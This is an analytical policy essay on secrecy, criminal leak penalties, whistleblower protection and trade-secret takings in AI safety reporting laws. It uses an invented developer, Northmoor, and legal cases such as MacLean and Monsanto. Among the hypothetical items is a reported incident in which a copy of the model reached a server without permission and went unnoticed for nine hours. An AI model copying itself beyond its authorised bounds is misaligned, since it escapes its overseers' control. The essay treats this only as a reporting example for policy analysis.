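Few AI laws make it a separate offense for officials to leak confidential information. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is an exception. Article 42 provides for up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for someone who leaks a secret learned on duty or uses it for another purpose. But the article appears to be aimed at members of the national AI committee, which sets policy. Developers of the largest models send their safety results to the science ministry, whose staff would instead fall under the general criminal code, which sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for present and former officials who leak official secrets.

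Article 19 of China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires institutions and individuals involved in safety assessments and inspections to keep state secrets, commercial secrets and personal information confidential. The measures themselves set no penalty for breaching this duty, so an inspector who leaked a company's training data would face punishment under other laws, such as the criminal law on commercial secrets.

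The EU's AI Act leaves penalties for officials to staff rules and national law, and its own large fines apply to companies. California's SB 53 also penalizes developers and creates no offense for a state employee who leaks an incident report. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House, has no such offense either. The Trade Secrets Act would make a leak by the Under Secretary's staff a federal crime, but it would not cover the staff of a state attorney general who had opted in to receive the same reports, and a leak by them might break no criminal law, depending on the state.

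### Is the argument for criminal penalties sound?

The gaps look like a reason to add a criminal penalty to every AI reporting law. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Leaks of safety submissions do serious damage that nobody can undo.
2. Civil remedies come too late to repair the damage.
3. The threat of prosecution prevents leaks that lesser sanctions, such as dismissal, would not prevent.

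The claim about damage is true of some items in Northmoor's file. Once item A is online, attackers can keep copies whatever a court orders, and a rival that has read item B cannot forget the recipe. The claim is much less true of item C, the test result, or item D. Northmoor might lose customers if either were published, but they would be reacting to accurate information about its model. The damage therefore supports an offense for leaking working attacks and training methods, but not one that covers everything a developer sends.

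The claim about civil remedies is stronger. The Supreme Court held in Chrysler that companies like Northmoor cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, and federal employees are mostly immune from personal liability for harm they cause while doing their jobs. A company can sometimes sue the government. In Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA (2005), the federal appeals court in Washington allowed a drug company to seek damages from the agency for posting the company's trade secrets on a public website. But money would not help a hospital that had lost its patient records in an attack using item A, and the hospital might never be able to trace the attack to the leak.

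Prosecution, too, comes after the leak, so the argument for criminal penalties depends entirely on whether the threat of prosecution would deter someone from leaking the hospital's information in the first place.

Prosecutors rarely use the Trade Secrets Act. TRAC, a Syracuse University project that collects federal enforcement data, lists two prosecutions for part of fiscal year 2026 in *Disclosure of confidential information generally*. Nextgov was already calling such prosecutions rare in 1996. The federal government has more than two million civilian employees, so an official who knew how few prosecutions there were would not think prosecution likely. The count does not show whether leaks are widespread but not pursued, or whether most people obey the law.

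Some of the cases have little to do with companies. In October 2024 a pretrial services officer in Washington, Dameshia Cooper, pleaded guilty to disclosing confidential information. According to the Justice Department's *Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency Employee Pleads Guilty* (2024), she looked up a man under court supervision and gave his photograph and home address to a member of a rival gang. The press release does not name the offense, but the one-year maximum and mandatory removal match section 1905. Cases like this are a poor guide to what would happen to an official who told a reporter about a developer's incident.

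The nearest parallel to a leaked safety submission comes from banking. Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards was a senior adviser at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that tracks money laundering. She gave a BuzzFeed News reporter suspicious activity reports, which banks must file confidentially when they suspect a crime. Her disclosures led to a worldwide investigation by journalists, including the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), according to the ICIJ's *FinCEN Files source sentenced to six months in prison*. The Justice Department's *Former Senior FinCEN Employee Sentenced To Six Months In Prison* records that she also passed on other sensitive government information.

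Edwards leaked despite facing up to five years in prison, a much heavier penalty than the Trade Secrets Act's. According to the ICIJ, she told the court that she had leaked after official complaints were ignored and that she hoped the publicity would push Congress to act. Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, also gave confidential records to news organizations, violating a law with a five-year maximum sentence. The Justice Department's *IRS Contractor Pleads Guilty to Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations* announced his plea, and a judge later sentenced him to the full five years.

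These two cases suggest that the threat works badly on people who think they are exposing wrongdoing, though they don't prove that it fails, because the officials it deterred never appeared in court. The threat also does little to deter careless staff, who don't expect to leak anything, or foreign spies, who already risk longer sentences for espionage. It should work best on someone like Cooper, who has a private reason to share a file and a job to lose. Even then, criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Limiting access to Northmoor's file to eight officials and recording each time they open it may prevent more leaks than raising the maximum sentence from one year to three.

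A criminal penalty can also suppress disclosures that are lawful and useful, an effect the three premises leave out. An official deciding whether to publish the government's own score for Northmoor's model risks prosecution if they misread the law, but commits no crime by staying silent. The prosecution figures show that this risk is tiny, but a cautious lawyer will still mention it, and the FOIA policy does not clearly cover information that an agency publishes on its own initiative. Legislators could reduce this effect by making written approval from a named officer a complete defense.

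The argument supports a narrow offense covering anyone, including contractors and state officials, who knowingly discloses a working attack or a trade secret without authority. It does not justify a year in prison for revealing that a safeguard failed.

### The air marshal's text message

Edwards described herself as a whistleblower. Federal law protects some employees who disclose wrongdoing or danger. The leading case on how this protection interacts with secrecy rules is Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean (2015).

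Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal in Las Vegas. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its marshals on an al Qaeda plot to hijack passenger flights. A few days later it sent them an unencrypted text message canceling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. MacLean thought the cancellations were dangerous and illegal. A supervisor told him that the agency wanted to save money on hotels, and an agent in the inspector general's office told him that nothing could be done. He then told an MSNBC reporter about the cancellations. After the story came out and members of Congress objected, the TSA put the marshals back on the flights within 24 hours.

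The TSA later discovered his role and fired him in 2006 for disclosing "sensitive security information", a category of unclassified material that its regulations forbade him to reveal. The agency had not labeled the message that way when sending it.

The Whistleblower Protection Act bars agencies from punishing an employee for disclosing what the employee reasonably believes is evidence of a violation of law or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The act does not protect a disclosure that is "specifically prohibited by law", or one that an executive order requires to be kept secret for national defense or foreign affairs. The government argued that the first exception applied to MacLean's disclosure.

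The Supreme Court disagreed, seven to two. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that Congress had repeatedly written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same section but only "law" here, so a regulation did not count. Otherwise, an agency could escape the whistleblower act by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees, had raised a similar concern. According to its *Supreme Court Decision in DHS v. MacLean Upholds Whistleblower Protections* (2015), the office had warned in its brief that agencies could label too much information as secret and enforce the rules selectively against critics.

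The government also argued that a statute told the TSA to make those regulations. But the statute required the TSA to prohibit a disclosure only if it decided that the disclosure would be detrimental to transportation security. The Court concluded that Congress had authorized the TSA to create a prohibition but had not created one itself. It also distinguished between statutes that exempt information from FOIA and statutes that prohibit disclosure.

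Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Kennedy, agreed that regulations were not "law" but thought that this statute did prohibit the disclosure, because it ordered the agency to act. She noted that Congress could have changed the result by adding a few words to say that such disclosures "are prohibited". She also objected that the decision left important disclosures to the whims of individual employees. The majority called the government's similar fears legitimate but left it to Congress or the president to address them.

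The decision did not settle whether MacLean had reasonably believed the cancellations were dangerous, and the case went back for a ruling on that.

### What MacLean leaves of an official's protection

Suppose a Commerce Department official learns that Northmoor's model scored 31 percent on the simulated break-ins, above the company's own danger threshold, and that Northmoor plans to release it anyway. She tells a newspaper, and the department fires her.

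MacLean would support the whistleblower if the department relied on its own regulation or on a "controlled unclassified information" mark. It would probably also help her against the FRONTIER Act's FOIA exemption for verification reports, because the exemption does not prohibit disclosure. The bill's need-to-know rule is harder to classify. It does not expressly forbid disclosure, which suggests it would not remove her protection. But Sotomayor pointed out that the Senate committee behind the whistleblower provision had treated a comparable law as a prohibition. That law made the director of central intelligence responsible for protecting sources and methods.

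The Trade Secrets Act would be the official's main problem. The lower court's opinion in *MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security*, available on FindLaw, placed the act "squarely" among the statutes that specifically prohibit disclosure. It relied on Kent v. General Services Administration (1993), a decision of the board that hears federal employees' appeals. If the act covers the 31 percent score, she loses her protection for telling the newspaper, however dangerous the model is.

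Argus Leader, a case about a newspaper's request for food-stamp data, may have inadvertently weakened the official's position. It widened FOIA's Exemption 4 and so probably also widened the Trade Secrets Act, which covers at least as much. As a result, there may be fewer company secrets that a federal employee can safely reveal. A court could avoid this result by holding that "specifically prohibited" requires a more definite category than "operations". The act's knowledge requirement adds to the problem because, under Wallington, an agency's own policy can help make information confidential. An agency might use a policy to bring a document within the criminal statute, then deny whistleblower protection on the ground that a statute prohibits the document's disclosure. The official's lawyer should argue that this would largely defeat the purpose of MacLean.

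She has safer options than a newspaper. The whistleblower act also protects disclosures to the Office of Special Counsel or an agency's inspector general, even of information that a statute prohibits her from disclosing. It protects disclosures of unclassified information to Congress too. Whether these routes help the public depends on what the recipient does. MacLean tried the inspector general's office first without success, and Edwards claimed a similar experience. An inspector general can investigate why the Commerce Department is holding back a test result, but that may take months, and Northmoor is six weeks from launch.

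Contractors have different risks and protections. The private engineer who tests Northmoor's model is mostly outside the Trade Secrets Act, but the federal statute for contractors' employees protects disclosures only to listed recipients, such as Congress, inspectors general and officials who oversee the contract. Newspapers are not listed, so the engineer's employer could fire him for talking to one and sue him under his confidentiality agreement.

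British law ties whistleblower protection to the criminal law even more directly. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a disclosure does not qualify for protection if making it is an offense. Today, an official at the UK AI Security Institute who revealed item D to a newspaper might be protected if they met the strict conditions for disclosures to the press. If Parliament copied the financial services model for AI, the same disclosure would become a crime and the official would lose that protection. Legislators who borrow that model should therefore add an express exception for whistleblowers, or at least a gateway for disclosures to a named watchdog.

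### Protection for developers' employees

A developer's own employees need protection from the developer. Northmoor's engineers probably know more than any official about what happened on March 3, and they commit no offense under the Trade Secrets Act by talking about it. But they risk losing their jobs, and Northmoor might sue them for revealing its secrets.

SB 53 protects covered employees, a limited group who deal with critical safety risks, when they report concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. A developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent these reports, or retaliate against an employee for making them. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.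 Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

A salesperson who happened to see the March 3 logs would not be a covered employee under SB 53, though California's general whistleblower law might protect a report that Northmoor had broken the law. SB 53's catastrophic-risk ground might also fail for item D, since staff found no damage outside the company, and its list of permitted recipients does not include journalists.

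Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an individual is not liable under trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A Northmoor engineer could therefore show the Attorney General part of item B to prove that the company had lied about its computing power. The immunity would not protect an engineer who revealed a secret because she believed that a lawful practice was dangerous.

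SB 53 gives no such protection to the state officials who receive these reports. An employee of the Office of Emergency Services who thought her superiors were ignoring a dangerous incident would have to rely on the California Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers state employees who disclose improper government activity or a significant threat to public health or safety. That act does not authorize disclosures that other law prohibits, so her protection would again depend on the exact wording of the secrecy rule.

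The EU gives developers' employees more protection. Since August 2026, its Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act violations, and it can protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. An engineer in Northmoor's Dublin office might therefore be protected if they told a newspaper before the launch that item A exists. Separate staff rules let AI Office officials report serious wrongdoing to other EU institutions if their own does not deal with it, but give them no comparable right to go to the press.

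## Whether confidentiality makes developers more candid

Whistleblowers matter most when a developer has kept something from the government. Supporters of secrecy duties argue that strong protection would make this rarer, because a company that trusts officials with its secrets will tell them more. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers hold back facts that they fear will leak.
2. Legal protection reduces that fear.
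3. Developers who are less afraid send fuller reports.
4. Officials use the fuller reports to reduce risk.

If any of these is false, the public gives up information and gets no extra safety in return.

### What developers are afraid of

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) lists four things that could discourage a developer from reporting. Rivals might obtain its commercial secrets, news of an incident might hurt its reputation, the report might expose it to lawsuits, and rivals might not report when it does. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024), which includes interviews with experts, describes a similar "reporting gap" and adds that companies worry about poor security at the organizations that receive their information.

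Neither paper measures how much developers leave out. Kolt did his work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors also worked. They were well placed to know what a developer fears, but the company has an interest in reporting rules that protect it.

Still, the first premise is plausible, especially for details. Northmoor, the invented developer, could report its March 3 incident (item D) in two sentences or in ten pages. Two sentences would be enough to report that a copy of its model got into a server without permission. Ten pages might also explain why nobody noticed for nine hours, which is more useful to a regulator and more embarrassing to Northmoor. A statute can fairly easily require the basic facts, but requiring a frank explanation is much harder.

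The second premise is weaker, because a secrecy duty addresses only some of these fears. It lowers the risk that an official will hand item B, the training recipe, to a rival. It does not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the agency's computers. It also gives little protection from lawsuits if the government can use the report against the company, as state attorneys general could under the FRONTIER Act. Northmoor's lawyers might still advise the company to write only two sentences, even if they trust the state to keep the report out of the newspapers.

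### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation has the best-known system for getting people to report mistakes that others may have missed. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

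The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting program in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. But pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976. It now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected about two million.

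NASA's aviation safety reporting system keeps reporters' identities secret but publishes much of what they report. Suppose a pilot descends below her assigned altitude and sends NASA an account, with her name and contact details on a separate strip. An analyst with aviation experience reads it and may call her with questions. NASA then returns the strip to her, stamped with the date, and removes details from the report that could identify her or her airline. If the report describes a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA can alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA also puts many of the reports in a database that anyone can search.

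She also gets limited immunity. An FAA regulation forbids the agency to use her report in an enforcement action. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if the violation was inadvertent, she had no other violation in the past five years, and she filed her report within ten days of the event or of learning about the violation. The program does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes on reports of them with the names attached.

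It is hard to tell how much of the system's success comes from confidentiality and how much from immunity. The FAA's first attempt suggests that immunity was not enough while the regulator read the reports. But the move to NASA changed who received the reports as well as how well they were protected, so it does not isolate the effect of confidentiality. Britain's equivalent, CHIRP, has offered confidentiality without immunity since 1982 and receives far fewer reports, but Britain also has far fewer pilots and a separate mandatory scheme, so the difference is weak evidence that immunity matters. Pilots' associations in the United States advise members to file with NASA after any possible violation, which would make little sense without the immunity. Many pilots probably file because they get immunity, and feel able to admit that they were tired or confused because the reports are confidential.

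Most current proposals would give AI developers less protection. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act protect incident reports from disclosure to varying degrees, but neither gives a developer immunity for reporting an incident. There is good reason to withhold it, since many of the incidents these laws cover, such as deaths, resemble the accidents that the aviation system excludes. Item D is closer to a near miss, and limited immunity might be worth offering for such incidents.

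The aviation system also protects individuals, who are hard to identify among hundreds of thousands of pilots, whereas Northmoor would often be identifiable even if its name were removed from a report.

### The record of cyber-threat sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 combined confidentiality with legal protection for companies that voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators", which are technical clues such as the address of a server that hackers are using. The act exempts the indicators from FOIA. Companies that follow its procedures have a defense against lawsuits over the sharing, and regulators generally cannot use the indicators to take action against the companies' lawful activities.

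In 2016 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), created a free system called Automated Indicator Sharing. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the department's inspector general, reports how many participants the system had and how many indicators and defensive measures they shared.

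| Year | Participants | Of which non-federal | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 |

The act's main protections were in force throughout this period, so they cannot explain why the volume fell by 93 percent in two years and then recovered. The auditors found other causes. A federal participant that had shared about 9 million items stopped sharing in 2022. The Record, quoting the inspector general's 2024 audit, reported that the participant had unspecified security concerns about transferring information from its own system. The cybersecurity agency also lacked a strategy for recruiting and keeping participants.

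Most of the recovery came from one private cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024. It supplied more than 8 million items, making up 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the federal collection. Without them, the 2024 total would have been less than 2.3 million.

Volume is also a poor measure of candor, because a company can send thousands of server addresses without explaining how an intruder got into its own network. DHS OIG (2022) found in an earlier audit that the agency had made limited progress in improving the quality of threat information in 2019 and 2020, when participation was growing.

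The protections may still have been useful. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), from Congress's audit office, concluded that the act had helped sharing and that, before it, outside organizations had no readily available way to share threat information. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews by seven inspectors general, found that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024. The agencies also used email, briefings and other systems, so a company that left the automated system may have kept talking to the FBI. Officials at the cybersecurity agency told auditors that the volume of sharing would probably fall if the act expired.

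The act has since lapsed twice, during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The audits cover earlier years, so they cannot show whether companies stopped sharing during the lapses. Business groups say that lapses put sharing at risk, including through Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The latest extension runs to December 11, 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has voted to renew the act through 2035 as part of a defense bill. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will not agree to a long renewal without a provision on free speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)).

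The cyber record may understate how much confidentiality would matter for AI, because a threat indicator usually describes what an attacker did, whereas item D describes Northmoor's own failure. Still, the record is evidence against the simple form of the third premise. Companies may need legal protection before they will share anything, but they also need a system that works and a reason to keep using it.

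### Proposals for AI reporting

AI governance researchers have mostly proposed confidentiality alongside other measures. Kolt and colleagues would give the government details of how a developer trains its models, but give other developers and independent experts only information about risks, incidents and safeguards. Northmoor's rivals could therefore learn about item A, the weakness in its safeguards, but not about item B. Reports to these outside recipients could omit the developer's name, but a government agency with good security would normally know who had sent each report.

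They also try to encourage companies to take part. Only developers that contributed information would receive what others shared, and each might pay a deposit, returned gradually if it reported in good faith. If reporting became compulsory, they would add penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting and protection from some legal liability. The liability protection resembles the pilots' immunity, but legislators would have to define it narrowly. A rule that protected everything Northmoor disclosed could let it escape responsibility for harm to a hospital by reporting the cause.

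O'Brien and colleagues propose a government coordinator that would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to agencies able to respond. They suggest several possible hosts, including what was then the US AI Safety Institute, partly because companies might worry less about reporting to a body that does not regulate them. The FAA brought in NASA for a similar reason. They also recommend the 2015 cybersecurity act as a model for the legislation, but their paper came out in June 2024, three months before the audit that documented the collapse in automated sharing. Legislators who follow this advice should therefore copy the act's legal protections and budget separately for recruitment and technical support.

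*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, recommends compulsory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users. The government could keep developers' reports confidential but share anonymized findings with other companies that might benefit. The report argues that such systems work best for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce, or when reporters get some legal protection. Item A fits the first condition well, because Northmoor does not want criminals to misuse its model either. Item C, the 31 percent score on simulated break-ins, fits less well if publishing it would delay a profitable launch.

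By 2026 the discussion also covered models that developers use only inside their own companies, as in Kodama and Chen's account of California's quarterly risk summaries. Candor matters especially for these models because customers and independent researchers cannot test them. If Northmoor left item D out of its reports, the state would probably learn of it only from an employee.

### What officials do with the reports

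Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the agency. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer that discovers, partway through training, that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer reports this to the coordinator, and federal agencies use the model to find and fix the weaknesses. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect. In this scenario, secrecy helps because it gives defenders time before anyone else knows what to look for.

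A real agency might not respond so well. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a coordinator would need about $8 million a year at first to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, including staff who can understand them. In the cybersecurity audits, IC OIG found that the Commerce Department shared threat information only when required to, and shared none with the private sector in 2023 or 2024. The FRONTIER Act would put its new Under Secretary in that department. A new office could behave differently, but a statutory duty to alert affected companies would be safer than relying on its initiative.

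Opponents of secrecy object more broadly that a developer could be completely candid with the agency and still fix nothing, because a confidential report creates no public pressure. If Northmoor's 31 percent score were public, hospitals could refuse to buy the model, insurers could charge more to cover it, and journalists could ask why the company was launching it. Bommasani and colleagues argue that publishing verified safety results can make companies compete to be safer.

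Secrecy can also contribute to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Officials who test Northmoor's model may talk to the company's engineers every week and never meet the people a failure would harm. They may hope to work for the company later. If the company can refuse to provide its next model, they also have a reason not to upset it. Outsiders often limit these pressures by comparing what the agency knew with what it did, but they cannot do this if the reports are secret.

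For about two decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept some safety reports on medical devices in a database that the public could not search. Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and the FDA puts most of these reports in a public database. But it let some companies report familiar problems in summaries, which went into the closed database. Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that companies had reported more than 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which close wounds inside the body, while the closed database received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions.

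A surgeon who checked the public database would have concluded that staplers rarely misfired. The FDA had fuller figures but still classed staplers among the lowest-risk devices. In the same month as the news report, it announced it had received more than 41,000 reports about surgical staplers and staples since 2011, including 366 about deaths. It then ended the summary program and released the old data, and in 2021 it moved staplers for internal use into a stricter class.

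The stapler case supports the third premise to some extent, since companies reported in large numbers when the public could not see the reports. The information then failed to reach surgeons, but that does not prove regulatory capture. The FDA wanted to avoid processing thousands of near-identical reports, and an overworked agency can miss a pattern without favoring anyone. But even a yearly count of malfunctions for each type of device would have let outsiders ask why the FDA considered staplers so safe.

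### Does compulsory reporting remove the need for trust?

If the law requires Northmoor to report and punishes it for lying, the agency does not have to win the company's trust first. This is a good reply to the claim that candor requires total secrecy. It also partly eases the worry about capture, because officials who can demand the next report have less reason to please the company. On this view, confidentiality matters most for voluntary arrangements such as CAISI's testing, which a developer can leave.

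However, compulsory reporting works only if someone can tell when a report is missing or incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance with mandatory reporting can be low, as with bad reactions to vaccines. Northmoor's engineers would also be the first to decide whether item D counted as a critical safety incident. Audits and whistleblower protection make it riskier to misclassify an incident deliberately, so they do more for candor than a promise of secrecy would, at least for the basic facts.

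A reporting duty can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers who must disclose their safety test results may test less rigorously. California's rule on internal use has this problem because it requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, so a developer that assesses less has less to send. Large developers must also publish a framework, which limits how far they can cut back on assessments without it being obvious. A stronger rule would specify the minimum tests as well as the report. Northmoor could then still write only two sentences about what went wrong on March 3, but it would have to run the required tests.

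## How trade secret rights and promises of secrecy limit publication

A government might promise Northmoor secrecy for everything it submits, so that the company sends ten pages instead of two. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and a trade secret can be property. If Congress guarantees secrecy and later lets an agency publish the submissions, the developer may be able to claim what its secrets were worth.

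The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), a case about pesticides.

### Monsanto's three batches of data

Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it needed to register its pesticides. In 1978 Congress amended the pesticide law to let the EPA release most of these data to the public, even if that revealed trade secrets. The amendments also let the EPA use one company's data to assess a later applicant's product. Monsanto sued, and a district court held the new provisions unconstitutional and barred the EPA from applying them.

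The Supreme Court first asked whether Monsanto owned anything that the government could take. State law generally defines property, and Missouri law treated trade secrets as property, so the Constitution protected Monsanto's data to the extent that they were trade secrets under that law.

The Court then asked whether publication would upset Monsanto's "reasonable investment-backed expectations", meaning roughly what the company was entitled to count on when it spent its money and handed over the data. Hoping for secrecy was not enough, and the answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

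Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide law protected product formulas but did not address disclosure of health and safety data. Monsanto could point to the Trade Secrets Act, the criminal law against leaks by federal employees, but the Court held that this act did not guarantee confidentiality. Pesticides had long worried the public, and a company in that business should have realized that the government might one day decide to publish the data. The EPA could therefore disclose data submitted before that date without paying.

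From October 22, 1972, until September 30, 1978, the law let a company designate its trade secrets when it submitted them and prohibited the EPA from disclosing them. The Court held that this explicit guarantee created a reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Publishing data Monsanto submitted in this period would be a taking if the data were trade secrets under Missouri law, Monsanto had designated them as trade secrets when it submitted them, and publication conflicted with the statute's guarantee.

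After September 30, 1978, companies had notice under the amended law that the EPA could disclose health and safety data. Monsanto could accept that condition in return for registration, or sell the pesticide only abroad. The Court held that there was no taking as long as the company knew the conditions and they were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

A toxicity study that Monsanto filed in the last week of September 1978 could entitle it to compensation, while the same study filed a week later could not, because only the earlier filing came with a promise of secrecy. The study would be equally valuable to a rival in either week.

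Justice O'Connor disagreed about the oldest data. She pointed out that officials faced criminal punishment under the Trade Secrets Act, whereas the 1972 provision set no penalty for disclosure without intent to defraud. She saw no reason for companies to have a stronger expectation of secrecy under the 1972 provision. Her objection seems right about what companies believed at the time, but the majority's view is the law. A developer that gives a federal agency its secrets today, protected only by the Trade Secrets Act, would have a weak claim to compensation if the agency disclosed them.

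### The law survived

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court found "no constitutional infirmity" in the challenged provisions of the pesticide law and vacated the district court's judgment. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) likewise summarizes the decision as upholding the provisions. The Court added in a footnote that nothing in its opinion prohibits the EPA from disclosing the data as the statute allows. Hattingh, who proposed a public-interest limit on developers' redactions, makes the common mistake of writing that the Court struck down part of the law and ruled that the EPA could not break its promise.

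Monsanto could sue the government for compensation after a disclosure, under the Tucker Act, in what is now the Court of Federal Claims. Because that remedy existed, it could not get an injunction to stop the disclosure.

In an emergency, an agency that Congress has authorized to publish trade secrets can warn hospitals immediately and leave disputes over compensation to be settled later, even if they take years. The money would normally come from a standing federal fund for court judgments, not the agency's own budget. However, an official who released a trade secret without authority from Congress would still be subject to the Trade Secrets Act, even if the agency was willing to pay.

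The Court also limited which losses count as a taking. A trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives its owner over competitors, so the government may owe compensation if publication lets a rival improve its own product. But if publication reveals that a pesticide has harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the lost profits are not a taking. On this reasoning, if the agency published the 31 percent score from Northmoor's simulated break-ins (item C) and half its hospital customers left as a result, Northmoor would have no claim for those lost sales.

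The district judge thought publication served no purpose, since the EPA checked each product and the label gave the public enough information. The Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide how much disclosure was right. It added that disclosure lets outsiders check the EPA's decisions and judge risks specific to their own use of a product. A hospital with unusually old servers has the same reason to want more than an official assurance that Northmoor's model is safe.

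The 1972 promise also covered more than the EPA had expected. Congress had protected "trade secrets" without defining the term. The EPA thought it meant mostly formulas and manufacturing processes, but companies won a series of lawsuits establishing that it could include health and safety data. As a result, the EPA could not disclose much of the evidence on which it had approved pesticides. The FRONTIER Act does not define "trade secrets" either, which could lead to the same disputes.

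### Philip Morris and secrecy without a promise

Monsanto had already handed over its data, but the companies in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), a case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, sued before handing over anything.

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state a list of the ingredients in each brand, in descending order of quantity. The state could publish a list if there was a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that publication "could reduce risks to public health" and the attorney general advised that it would not be an unconstitutional taking. The companies had tried and failed to copy one another's formulas by chemical analysis. They argued that the lists would make copying much easier, and the state did not dispute this.

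The companies won by two votes to one, and this law was blocked. Judge Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, weighed the companies' expectations, the economic impact and the character of the government's action.

Massachusetts had never promised to keep the lists secret, but Torruella concluded from existing law that the companies had at least some reasonable expectation of secrecy. Massachusetts had protected trade secrets since at least 1868. The federal government collected only a combined list that did not identify brands, and Texas collected lists by brand but kept trade secrets confidential. Even food manufacturers could write "spices" or "flavoring" on a label without giving details. The potential loss was also enormous, since a brand such as Marlboro was worth billions of dollars.

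Those two factors might not have been enough. The deciding factor for Torruella was that the state could destroy a valuable secret whenever publication "could" help, which he considered a very low standard. He might have reconsidered if the law had been tailored to protecting health. Minnesota, for instance, required companies to report publicly whether their products contained certain substances, such as arsenic and ammonia, and the companies had complied without complaint.

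Massachusetts also argued that a company could keep its secrets by not selling in the state. Torruella answered that Monsanto had received valuable benefits in exchange for its data, including a registration and a period of exclusive use for new ingredients, and that permission to sell a legal product was not comparable. The Supreme Court later took a similar view in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), which concerned raisins, but it distinguished Monsanto as a case about dangerous products and information on their hazards. The government would presumably argue that a frontier model is a dangerous product like Monsanto's pesticides, while the developer would rely on Horne.

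The decision is a weaker precedent than it looks because no two judges agreed on both the test and the result. By Torruella's account, Judge Selya, who cast the second vote for the result, would have found a taking whenever a government disclosed a secret that its owner reasonably expected to keep, without weighing public health. Holland & Knight (2004) notes that the dissenting judge, Lipez, agreed with Torruella on the three-part test. The First Circuit's decisions also bind federal courts only in Puerto Rico and four New England states, so a judge hearing a challenge to California's or New York's AI law need not follow them.

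The remedy might also differ today. The tobacco companies got an injunction, but in Knick v. Township of Scott (2019) the Supreme Court indicated that courts should not ordinarily block a government's action if the owner can obtain compensation afterward. A state's disclosure law is therefore less likely to be blocked, and the state is more likely to have to pay compensation.

### Two invented statutes

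Suppose Congress is choosing between two AI laws in 2027. The Sealed Files Act would forbid an agency, without exception, to disclose any trade secret that a developer designates when submitting it. The Open Findings Act would warn developers that the agency may publish its conclusions about dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards, along with the facts needed to understand those conclusions. It would keep training methods and working attacks confidential.

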